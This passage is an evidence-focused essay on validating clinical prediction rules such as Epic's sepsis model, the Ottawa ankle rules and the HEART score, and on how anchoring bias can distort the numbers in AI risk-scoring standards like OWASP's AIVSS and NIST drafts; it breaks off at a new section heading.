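Sepsis is an often fatal reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a cutoff. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation. They applied the unchanged model to 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

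| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged.

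Epic's sepsis prediction model had a c statistic of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames Epic's choice of outcome. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore trained the model to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but said the researchers and Epic disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts.

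Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cutoff, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital must tune the cutoff for its own staff. It also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic is right that a higher cutoff would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed at least as many cases. Tuning the cutoff also can't improve the c statistic, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

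External validations of the first version at other hospitals found c statistics from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other illnesses in sicker patients.

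Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version applied the same weights everywhere, whereas hospitals train the second on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version had c statistics of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, and did better at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each.

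| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| c statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan would catch far fewer cases if it used Emory's cutoff of 37, even though each had trained the model on its own patients. The model cannot reliably score patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, so the last row counts them separately. If Michigan's cutoff catches 60 per cent of the other 70 per cent of its sepsis cases, it catches about 42 per cent of the total.

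These results may still overstate the new version's performance. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. However, sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large distortion less likely. Replacing the old model has been slow. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

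### The Ottawa ankle rules

The study of the second Epic model did not test whether patients do better when staff get its alerts. Researchers have tested the use of the Ottawa ankle rules, which help emergency doctors decide whom to X-ray. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, the doctor orders an ankle X-ray only if the patient has pain or tenderness at certain points on the ankle bones or cannot put weight on the foot. The rules are a checklist in which every item has the same weight and the cutoff is one.

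The rules also caught all 37 fractures among 200 patients in Iran, far from where they were developed (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006, *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*). But with so few fractures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 8 per cent.

The first trial of their use, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), compared a hospital that adopted the rules with one that did not. Ankle X-rays fell by 28 per cent at the hospital that adopted them and rose at the other. In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (1995), Stiell, Wells and colleagues taught the rules to more than 200 doctors at eight Canadian hospitals, using a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters. The study covered 12,777 patients over two 12-month periods, one before the teaching and one after.

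The share of patients sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8 to 60.9 per cent, and it fell at every hospital. According to the forms they filled in, doctors followed the rules for 95 per cent of patients. Staff later found a missed fracture in about 0.5 per cent of patients who had no X-ray and 0.4 per cent of those who did. Seven patients had a missed fracture and no X-ray, and in six of those cases the doctor had not applied the rules correctly.

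All eight hospitals adopted the rules, so a general move away from X-rays could explain some of the fall. To address this, Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues (1997) randomised five Paris hospitals in *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France*. Doctors requested X-rays for 78.9 per cent of patients at the hospitals using the rules and 99 per cent at the others. When the researchers stopped the meetings and left only posters, the rate at the hospitals using the rules rose to 83.1 per cent.

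In a later programme in Ontario, experts gave one-hour sessions on the rules to staff from 63 hospitals. The staff rated the sessions highly, but at ten of the hospitals X-ray use went from 73 per cent before the sessions to 78 per cent after, a change that chance could explain. At five other hospitals, which had declined the sessions because they were already introducing the rules themselves, it fell from 75 to 65 per cent. This comparison is not a fair test of the sessions, because those five hospitals had chosen to act, but it suggests that a good rule and a popular lecture are not enough unless someone on site puts the rule into practice.

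### The HEART score in use

The HEART score, whose points Dutch cardiologists chose from experience, ranks patients with chest pain well by risk. Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, tested whether using it helps. Nine Dutch hospitals began with usual care, and every six weeks one of them, in random order, switched to calculating the score and receiving advice based on it. At most points in this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, some hospitals use the score and others don't, so the analysis can separate its effect from changes that happen everywhere over time.

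| | Usual care | HEART | Simple difference (points) | Difference allowing for time and hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious heart problem within six weeks | 22.2% | 18.9% | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Discharge within four hours | 30.9% | 34.8% | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| Outpatient visit within three months | 59.8% | 69.6% | +9.8 | −0.9 |

In the adjusted analysis, the two groups did not differ in how many patients were sent to outpatient clinics, although the unadjusted number was much higher with HEART.

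The trial tested whether HEART was safe, which the team defined in advance as raising the rate of serious heart problems by no more than 3 percentage points. The data ruled out an increase of more than 2.1 points. But HEART had no clear effect on admissions or tests, partly because doctors often ignored its advice. They kept 41 per cent of the low-risk patients for longer or gave them tests that the score did not call for. In more than half of these cases they gave no reason, and in another quarter they cited intuition. They may have feared sending home a patient with a heart problem, since 2 per cent of the low-risk group had one.

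A smaller American trial found larger benefits. It randomised 282 patients at one hospital to usual care or to a version of HEART with a second blood test after three hours. Doctors sent 40 per cent of the HEART group home without further heart tests, compared with 18 per cent of the usual-care group, and the typical stay was 10 hours instead of 22. Doctors still did not follow the advice for 29 per cent of low-risk patients. None of the 66 low-risk patients had a heart attack, died or needed a procedure within 30 days, but with so few patients the true rate could be above 4 per cent. One likely reason the Dutch trial found smaller benefits is that its hospitals already sent two-thirds of chest-pain patients home without admitting them.

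### Four levels of evidence

Thomas McGinn and colleagues ranked clinical decision rules by their evidence in a guide for doctors published in the journal JAMA in 2000.

| Level | Evidence | How doctors may use the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers derived the rule but tested it only on their own split data, in old databases or by statistical methods | Not yet, because it needs further testing |
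| 3 | One prospective test in a narrow group of patients | With caution, for similar patients |
| 2 | One large prospective test on varied patients, or several smaller tests in different settings | In various settings, with confidence in its accuracy |
| 1 | A prospective test on different patients, plus an impact study that shows better decisions and benefits | Widely, with confidence that it helps |

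The Ottawa rules are at level 1. HEART is at least at level 2, and whether it reaches level 1 depends on how much weight we give the small American trial. When hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic model, the main evidence for it was Epic's own analysis of 405,000 patient encounters, which belongs at level 4. An AI checklist whose drafters chose the points without outcome data hasn't reached even level 4.

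The ranking works only if studies report enough detail for readers to judge them. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, lists 27 items that authors should report. They include:

- when, where and from whom the researchers collected the data, and how the test setting differs from the original one;
- how they defined the outcome, over what period, and whether the people judging it knew the predictions;
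- the full model, so that others can apply it;
- the reasons for any cutoff;
- discrimination and calibration, with their uncertainty and results for key subgroups.

Wong and colleagues followed this guideline, and their paper reports both the different cutoffs and the patients left out of the test.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is for people who review such studies. Reviewers answer 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. They then judge the likely bias and whether the results apply to their own setting. Both tools are for medical models, and using them does not fix a poor study, but an organisation can ask a checklist vendor for the same details.

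### Whether standards and documentation change practice

In 1994 Shari Lawrence Pfleeger, Norman Fenton and Stella Page examined the evidence behind software engineering standards, of which there were already more than 250. They found that the standards endorsed methods that nobody had rigorously shown to be effective, and that people had too often relied on anecdote, gut feeling and expert opinion. They also noted that software standards mostly prescribe how people should work, while standards in other branches of engineering tend to specify the product. A laboratory can drop a bicycle helmet to see if it meets a standard, but testing a rule that every project needs a risk review requires comparing projects with and without one.

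Evidence about the use of AI documentation is similarly limited. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) found that only eight of 37 proposed ways to document data, models and systems came with evidence about their use. With 14 further papers included, the review found that staff often lacked the time or incentive to write documentation, and that it fitted poorly into their daily work.

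A 2021 study by Karen Boyd, one of the few experiments with a comparison group, gives some reason for optimism. In it, 23 machine learning engineers worked on a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and 11 of them also received a datasheet describing it. Those with the datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often. This is good evidence that documentation can help people notice problems, but the study was small and did not follow the engineers back to their jobs, where they may be under pressure to deliver a model.

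#### Language models in place of staff

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with a language model in place of staff. They gave the model the framework and told it to respond as one of four people at a lender, ranging from a senior executive to the owner of an AI system. The scenarios combined three problems, such as a possible disparity in lending, with two kinds of AI system. The model responded five times to each combination of role, problem and system, and a language model then scored the 120 responses.

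All 120 responses earned full marks for understanding the role and mapping who was responsible for what. The scorer judged that 57 would add value to the organisation's governance and that 22 would plausibly reduce risk. All 30 executive responses were judged to add value, compared with 3 of the 30 from system owners.

This is weak evidence about whether the framework works. Every simulated employee received the framework, so there is no comparison with employees who did not. The scoring rules also contributed to the gap between roles, because a response earned full marks only if it connected the problem to someone with the authority to act, which executives usually have themselves. The small P values show that the pattern would probably recur if the same model answered again, not that it would appear at real lenders. Simons and Broniatowski do not claim to predict how real employees would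 behave.

Simulated staff also lack the pressures that determine whether people follow a rule. A language model playing a Dutch emergency doctor would not have to fear sending home a patient who then dies. Simulation is still a useful, inexpensive way to prepare for a trial. If simulated system owners keep raising a problem that nobody in the scenario has the authority to fix, the drafters can ask real system owners whether they face it too.

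### A staggered rollout for an AI checklist

A trade association that plans to introduce a checklist anyway can test it by randomising the order in which its members start. Suppose ten large organisations each release 60 AI systems a quarter. In the first quarter, none of them uses the checklist. At the start of each later quarter, two more organisations, chosen by lot, adopt it, so all ten are using it by the sixth. The trial covers 3,600 deployments, half of them released under the checklist. Randomising individual deployments would require a smaller sample, but teams that had learned the questions on one project would probably apply them to the next.

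The main outcome could be whether an organisation rolls back a system for safety reasons within 90 days of release. If that normally happens to 5 per cent of systems, the trial has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall by half, but only about a 25 per cent chance of detecting a fall by a quarter. Serious incidents are too rare to be the main outcome, but the researchers should still count them.

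The HEART trial offers several practical lessons:

- **Hide the results from the judges.** Two cardiologists who did not know the score or the trial period classified the heart problems. A panel could judge the reasons for rollbacks in the same way.
- **Score the usual-care systems later.** Dutch doctors were not allowed to calculate HEART during usual care. A separate team could score those AI systems from their release documents and withhold the results until the trial ends, unless it finds an obvious danger. This also tests the score on systems that it has not yet influenced.
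- **Record what people do with the advice.** The form should require a reason whenever a team or board overrules the checklist, because so many Dutch doctors gave none.
- **Recruit spare organisations.** One large hospital withdrew a week before the HEART trial began, and the trial enrolled 3,666 patients instead of the planned 6,600.
- **Publish the plan early.** Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*, described the design years before they had results, which makes it harder to change the main outcome afterwards.

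The association should keep the questions, points and cutoff unchanged throughout the trial and decide beforehand how it will respond to each result. If rollbacks don't fall and boards often overruled the advice, the association should find out why they did before it changes any points. If boards followed the advice and rollbacks still didn't fall, the cutoff may be wrong or the reviews may not work, and the association has no grounds to require the checklist until it knows which.

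## Keeping provisional numbers from anchoring the drafters

A trial like the one above takes more than a year, and until it ends the association's members use the provisional points every day. By the time someone asks them whether autonomy deserves 3 points, they have seen that score hundreds of times.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) showed that people's estimates shift toward a number they have already seen. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the starting numbers by 55. Psychologists call the ratio of these differences, here about 36 per cent, the anchoring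 index. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A public consultation can easily repeat this procedure by accident. A form that asks "Should autonomy be worth more or less than 3 points?" makes every reviewer judge the draft weight before working out their own.

People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. So hiding a draft number doesn't remove every anchor. A reviewer who starts from the mildest case may still end up with a lower figure than one who starts from the worst.

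### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they are given, move away from it, and stop too soon. For example, a reviewer who thinks 3 points is too many might stop at 2 because it seems plausible, although 1 might have seemed equally plausible.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed selective accessibility instead. In their account, people who compare the true value with a proposed number think of facts that fit that number. A drafter who is asked whether autonomy is worth as much as 3 points would think of agents that went wrong on their own, and would still have those cases in mind when choosing a weight.

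Tests have cast doubt on both accounts. The replication database kept by FORRT, a network of researchers who promote reproducible science, lists a 2019 attempt to repeat a key selective-accessibility result as a failure. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the older idea with 898 participants in four studies. If people adjust step by step from an anchor, less time should leave them closer to it. In one study, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure was above or below some number. Their estimates were 1,567 km longer on average after high hints than after low ones. A time limit roughly halved the time they took but did not significantly strengthen the effect. The test was imperfect because people with the time limit did not report feeling more hurried.

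The dispute gives drafters a reason to judge a countermeasure by whether it has worked in experiments, since the theory behind it may be wrong.

### How strong the effect is

Researchers usually report the size of an anchoring effect as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

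The firmest evidence for anchoring comes from *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), known as the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological findings in 36 samples with 6,344 people. In the anchoring tests, participants saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low, then estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest or the number of babies born in the US each day. The four effect sizes ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, and all were statistically significant in every sample. Two of the other 12 findings did not replicate at all.

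These were trivia questions with extreme anchors, which favour a large effect. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers a much wider range of tasks. The average effect across its 2,601 results is 0.83, and it stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings. But the results vary greatly, and the effect was weaker or absent when the number was random, measured something else, or was only incidentally in view, and when people had incentives or help to resist it.

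A draft weight should anchor reviewers more strongly than a random number would, because it concerns exactly the quantity they have to judge and comes from people who have presumably thought about it. For the same reasons, some of the reviewers' movement towards it is reasonable.

The evidence for anchoring is weakest for what people will pay. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected their bids for ordinary goods. A later replication attempt, quoted by Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect overall, smaller than early studies reported. The answer format may also matter, since the anchoring effect vanished in the two studies where Röseler and colleagues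 replaced typed numbers with a visual scale or a choice between two options.

### Whether expertise protects people

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale took estate agents in Arizona to a house for sale and gave them information packets about it that differed only in the asking price. Researchers have since run similar experiments on people in many professions.

| Who answered | Low number and average answer | High number and average answer | Anchoring index |
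|---|---|---|---|
| 21 estate agents valuing a house | $65,900: $67,811 | $83,900: $75,190 | 41% |
| 52 junior lawyers sentencing a shoplifter | 3 months: 5.3 months | 9 months: 7.8 months | 42% |
| 23 people estimating the length of a software project | 2 months: 6.8 months | 20 months: 17.4 months | 59% |

Business students who valued the same house had an anchoring index of 48 per cent, so the agents' experience made little difference. However, an asking price is real information about a house, so agents have reason to take it into account. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates on Appraisal Judgment*, showed appraisers an anonymous expert's earlier valuation and found only a small, statistically insignificant shift towards it. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67 per cent among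 agents.

The sentencing study deals with the objection about real information. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) had the lawyers determine the prosecutor's demand themselves by rolling dice that were loaded to give 3 or 9. Most participants said the demand was irrelevant to their sentence, but those who rolled 9 gave longer sentences. The participants were junior lawyers with their first courtroom experience, though people often retell this as a study of judges. The study was also small, and its estimated effect was 0.80, with data compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 1.4.

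Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe in *Anchoring effect* an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and experienced judges set the sentence. Judges who heard a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who heard a demand of 12 months. Experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and differed mainly in being more certain of their decisions.

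*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 legal studies. The anchoring effect was 0.91 when high anchors were compared with low ones, and 0.58 when an anchor was compared with none. Correcting for publication bias lowered these to 0.62 and 0.40. In both comparisons, the effect was slightly smaller for legal professionals than for lay people, but the difference could be due to chance.

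The software figures come from a 2005 experiment by Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook. The anchor was a guess by a manager who admitted to having no experience of software projects. People who saw no guess estimated 8.3 months on average, so the high anchor shifted estimates much more than the low one did.

Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad then tested similar influences outside the laboratory. In a 2011 study they paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects, and put misleading information, such as a client's unrealistic hopes for a low cost, into some of the specifications. The effects were much smaller than in laboratory studies. Unlike reviewers of a draft standard, companies that expect to do the work lose money on a bad estimate and have procedures for estimating.

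### Precise numbers

In 2008, Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy asked people to guess a product's actual cost after seeing its retail price. The guesses stayed closer to the retail price when it was precise, such as $4,988, than when it was round, such as $5,000. One explanation is that people adjust in steps that match the number's precision, so they move in hundreds of dollars from $5,000 but in single dollars from $4,988. The same pattern appeared in Florida house sales, where houses with precise asking prices sold for closer to those prices.

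Later evidence is less clear. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that an anchor's precision had little or no effect on its influence. David Loschelder and colleagues reported in 2016 that more precise figures influenced amateurs more, but that experts gave less weight to implausibly precise ones.

AIVSS, OWASP's score for flaws in AI agents, has several values of this kind. For example, it multiplies a flaw's uplift by 0.97 if a working exploit exists. A reviewer who starts from 0.97 may suggest 0.95 or 0.98 and never consider 0.8. The second decimal place also makes the value look measured. The drafters may have started from a familiar figure themselves, since CVSS 3.1 used 0.97 for a flaw with functional exploit code.

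A drafter can avoid the problem by writing "close to 1" in the consultation text. The 0.67 floor for strong mitigation is better written as "about two-thirds". But rounding 0.67 up to 0.7 can move a flaw from Medium to High. If the band depends on a digit that nobody can defend, drafters should ask about the band in the consultation.

### From the laboratory to a drafting committee

None of these experiments involved a committee writing a standard. In most of them, one person answered one question within minutes. Reviewers of a standard have weeks to look for evidence and argue with each other, which might weaken anchoring. But the metastudy found that people who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less, and reviewers rarely know the right answer. Hardly anyone can know, for example, how far strong controls reduce the harm from a hijacked agent.

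A draft number can also survive for reasons unrelated to anchoring, and each needs a different remedy.

| Reason | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A reviewer who sees 0.67 suggests 0.7 but would have said 0.5 without it | Estimates made without the number differ from those made with it |
| Deference | A reviewer assumes that OWASP had data | The reviewer's estimate changes on learning that nobody measured the value |
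| Bargaining | California's drafters wanted 70 and 90 per cent and settled on 80 | Private estimates stay apart after the group has agreed |
| Cost of reopening the text | FIRST kept 4.0 as the start of the Medium band to match the previous version | Reviewers name a better number but vote for the old one |

Englich treats deference as a separate influence for the same reason. A judge can learn something about the appropriate sentence from a trained prosecutor's demand, but not from a roll of the dice. The legal studies found effects from both kinds of number.

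Labelling a number "chosen by the drafters" should reduce deference to it, but the dice experiment suggests that the label won't remove anchoring. OWASP calls 0.67 a "provisional anchor", but later drafts may still stay close to it.

### Countermeasures

Warning reviewers about anchoring is the easiest measure and probably the least useful. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *need for cognition, cognitive load, and forewarning do not moderate anchoring effects*, repeated earlier experiments and found that a warning made no difference. *Anchor effects in appraisals* (2020) tested property students before and after a course that covered anchoring, and the effect persisted. A chair also can't pick reviewers who resist anchoring, because tests of individual susceptibility are unreliable. Röseler, Weber and colleagues reached that conclusion from more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements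 of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*.

#### Private estimates before the number appears

Reviewers who write down an estimate before they see the draft cannot anchor on the draft's number. Their form should leave the value blank and ask about events, for example, "Of 100 attacks that would succeed against an agent without controls, how many would succeed against one with strong controls?" In experiments on advice, people who have already committed to an estimate usually move at most about a third of the way towards someone else's.

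Collecting private estimates before showing the draft does not always move final answers further from it. In a 2015 study by Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, people who saw advice before estimating ended up further from it than people who estimated first, apparently because they looked for reasons to differ. The advice in that study was close to what people typically guess anyway. The stronger argument for private estimates is that they leave a record. A committee with 30 blind answers can see that they run from 20 to 80, which it could not learn from 30 comments on a draft value of 0.67.

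The method fails if reviewers already know the number, so the committee should collect estimates before it publishes a draft. If a value is already published, such as 0.67, the committee can look for knowledgeable people who have not used AIVSS.

#### Ranges

A range shows how unsure a reviewer is, but people tend to start from a best guess and make the range too narrow. In the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, ranges that should have missed the truth 2 per cent of the time missed it about 30 per cent of the time.

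The wording of a question changes the kind of error people make. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values they thought the true figure had a 10 per cent chance of lying beyond. It lay beyond them 24 per cent of the time, so the group was too bold. A second group saw those values and judged the odds that the true figure lay beyond them. This group was too cautious, giving an average chance of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time. A facilitator could ask half the reviewers one version of the question and half the other. If the two halves support different bands, the panel doesn't know enough to choose between them.

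Reviewers should give the low and high ends before their best guess, so that they don't start from the guess. Printing the draft value as a range is less promising. In negotiation experiments published in 2015, Daniel Ames and Malia Mason found that some range offers moved the final price more than a single figure did.

#### Arguing the opposite

In a study published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer took a ten-year-old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers. The owner asked each expert for a valuation and mentioned a friend's estimate, which was either 2,800 or 5,000 marks depending on the expert. Half of the experts first had to give reasons against the friend's figure.

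| | Friend said 2,800 | Friend said 5,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument requested | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Argued against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Arguing against the figure removed two-thirds of the anchoring effect. The researchers derived the technique from the theory of selective accessibility, which has since lost support, and each cell of the table has only about 15 people. But the metastudy also found that debiasing reduced anchoring, so the technique is worth the few minutes it takes. Since a drafter doesn't know whether 0.67 is too high or too low, the form should ask for the strongest argument in each direction.

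Printing a rival number next to the provisional one might be a simpler way to reduce anchoring, but Bystranowski and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. A second number was associated with a smaller anchoring effect in studies that compared an anchor with none, but not in those that compared high anchors with low ones.

#### Anonymous rounds

Anonymous rounds of revision, as in the Delphi method, help reduce deference and bargaining because nobody knows which figure came from the chair or the largest company. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in 2, with 2 ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in 5 studies and worse in 1, with 2 ties.

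But the summary can become a new anchor. In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see the others' answers between rounds. The answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. A facilitator should therefore treat the first round as the main evidence of how far experts disagree. Sharing the experts' reasons along with their figures also gives them something to consider besides the middle value.

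### Language models as raters and drafters

Language models can also be anchored, so a committee that asks one to suggest weights or rate systems may not avoid the problem. In 2024, Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun added hints with different figures to estimation questions for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the answers shifted with the hints. Telling the model to ignore the hint or to reason step by step was not enough to prevent this.

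Rickard Stureborg and colleagues found a related problem the same year in models that grade text. When a model scored several qualities in one response, its earlier scores influenced the later ones. If a model fills in all ten AIVSS factors at once, a high rating for autonomy might likewise raise the rating for memory. The user can ask for each factor in a separate session.

These models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones, but the check is easy to repeat. A drafter can ask the same question 50 times with 0.67 in the prompt, 50 times with 0.40 and 50 times with no number, each time in a fresh session. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the model anchors on this question. If they don't, 0.67 may still have been in its training data, so leaving the number out of the prompt wouldn't make the estimate blind. The 50 answers in each set also shouldn't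 count as separate opinions, because they all come from one model.

### Testing whether the draft number moves reviewers

A standards group can measure anchoring in its own reviewers by showing the draft number to a random half of them. With 64 people in each half, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5. The corrected figure from the legal studies, which compares an anchor with no anchor, is 0.4, and detecting an effect of that size with the same probability takes about 100 people in each half.

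Suppose 128 reviewers estimate what share of a flaw's score should remain under strong mitigation.

| | Saw 0.67 | Saw a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 64 | 64 |
| Average estimate | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The difference is 0.08, or 0.53 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of about 0.03 to 0.13. It could matter in practice, since a flaw that scores 6.5 before mitigation would end up at 4.2 (Medium) with the first average and 3.7 (Low) with the second. The blind average better summarizes what the reviewers thought before the draft influenced them, though it isn't necessarily right.

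This design can miss anchoring when the draft value matches what reviewers would have said anyway, because both halves would then average 0.67. The group can guard against this by giving a third set of reviewers another candidate value, such as 0.40, and telling everyone truthfully that the drafters are considering several values. A fourth set could see 0.67 with a note that nobody measured it. If the note reduces the anchoring, part of the effect was deference.

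Few committees can find 128 reviewers, let alone 256. A smaller committee can instead randomise which numbers each reviewer sees. If 30 reviewers assess a draft with eight values, each sees four values chosen at random and four blanks, which gives 120 answers with a value shown and 120 without. Because one person's answers tend to lean the same way, the analyst can't treat the 240 answers as if they came from 240 people. The result applies only to the draft as a whole, since each value gets just 15 answers of each kind, too few to test it separately.

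### Counting the numbers that survive

The other test needs no volunteers. Someone lists every weight, cutoff and multiplier in the first public draft, then records whether each is unchanged, changed or gone in the final text. They also record the size of each change, since anchoring would produce small ones, such as a move from 0.67 to 0.70. The next version of AIVSS would make a good pilot. Version 0.8 has eight numbers to follow, excluding the equal weights and the values of 1.00, which have no effect: 0.97, 0.50, 0.83, 0.67, the half point for a partial factor, and the cutoffs at 4.0, 7.0 and 9.0.

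A high survival rate does not prove anchoring, because committees also keep good numbers. Canada kept its 80 per cent threshold and 15 per cent deduction when it revised the questions, and the published rules don't show whether anyone reconsidered the two numbers. The number of survivors is more informative when the committee also has blind estimates. Suppose 34 of 40 draft numbers survive, and 14 of those lie outside the middle half of the blind estimates for the same value. The committee can search its minutes and comments for the reason it kept each of those 14. If it finds new evidence, a compromise or a decision to avoid disruption, it can record that. If it finds that nobody discussed the number, it should reopen the question with the value left blank.

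## Deciding when a number is ready for a NIST or ISO text

After a committee has reopened its draft numbers and collected blind estimates, it still has to decide which numbers to print and whether to present them as examples or requirements. NIST and ISO both publish their drafting procedures and invite evidence at several points, but neither requires anyone to show that a weight or cutoff works before it goes into the text.

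### NIST's comment rounds

NIST wrote its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework by publishing drafts for comment. It released the first draft on 17 March 2022, the second on 18 August, and version 1.0 in January 2023. More than 240 organisations commented. NIST's staff decided what to change, without a vote. Commenters could send data, but NIST could keep a sentence that no data supported.

In the United States, private standards bodies write consensus standards, and government agencies take part as one group among many. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to help those bodies start sooner. NIST writes a "zero draft", a detailed first version of a standard, and proposes it to a standards body.

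| Step | What NIST does | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Offers several topics and asks which should come first | An existing body of scientific work on the topic |
| Concept paper or outline | Proposes a scope and a direction | Comments on what to include |
| Initial public draft | Publishes a full text | Comments on the text |
| Revision | Rewrites the draft, more than once if necessary | Further comments |
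| Handover | Submits the result to a standards body | Whatever that body's rules require |

The question about science comes at the start and covers the whole topic. A topic such as "scoring the risk of AI agents" could pass because many papers discuss it, even if no paper tests a multiplier that somebody adds two steps later.

Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST offered four topics and chose two, the public documentation of models and datasets and the testing of AI systems. Neither draft depends on weights or cutoffs. The documentation draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, appeared in July 2026 and lists the fields that a public description should or could contain. NIST took comments until 16 September and said that the next version might be the last. A field for the origin of each cutoff would fit well in such a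 template.

The testing draft is further behind. NIST (2025) published an outline and asked for comments by 12 September 2025. The draft will help organisations choose suitable tests without focusing on particular methods. A standards body that takes up either draft can still change it.

### Topics that NIST considers ready

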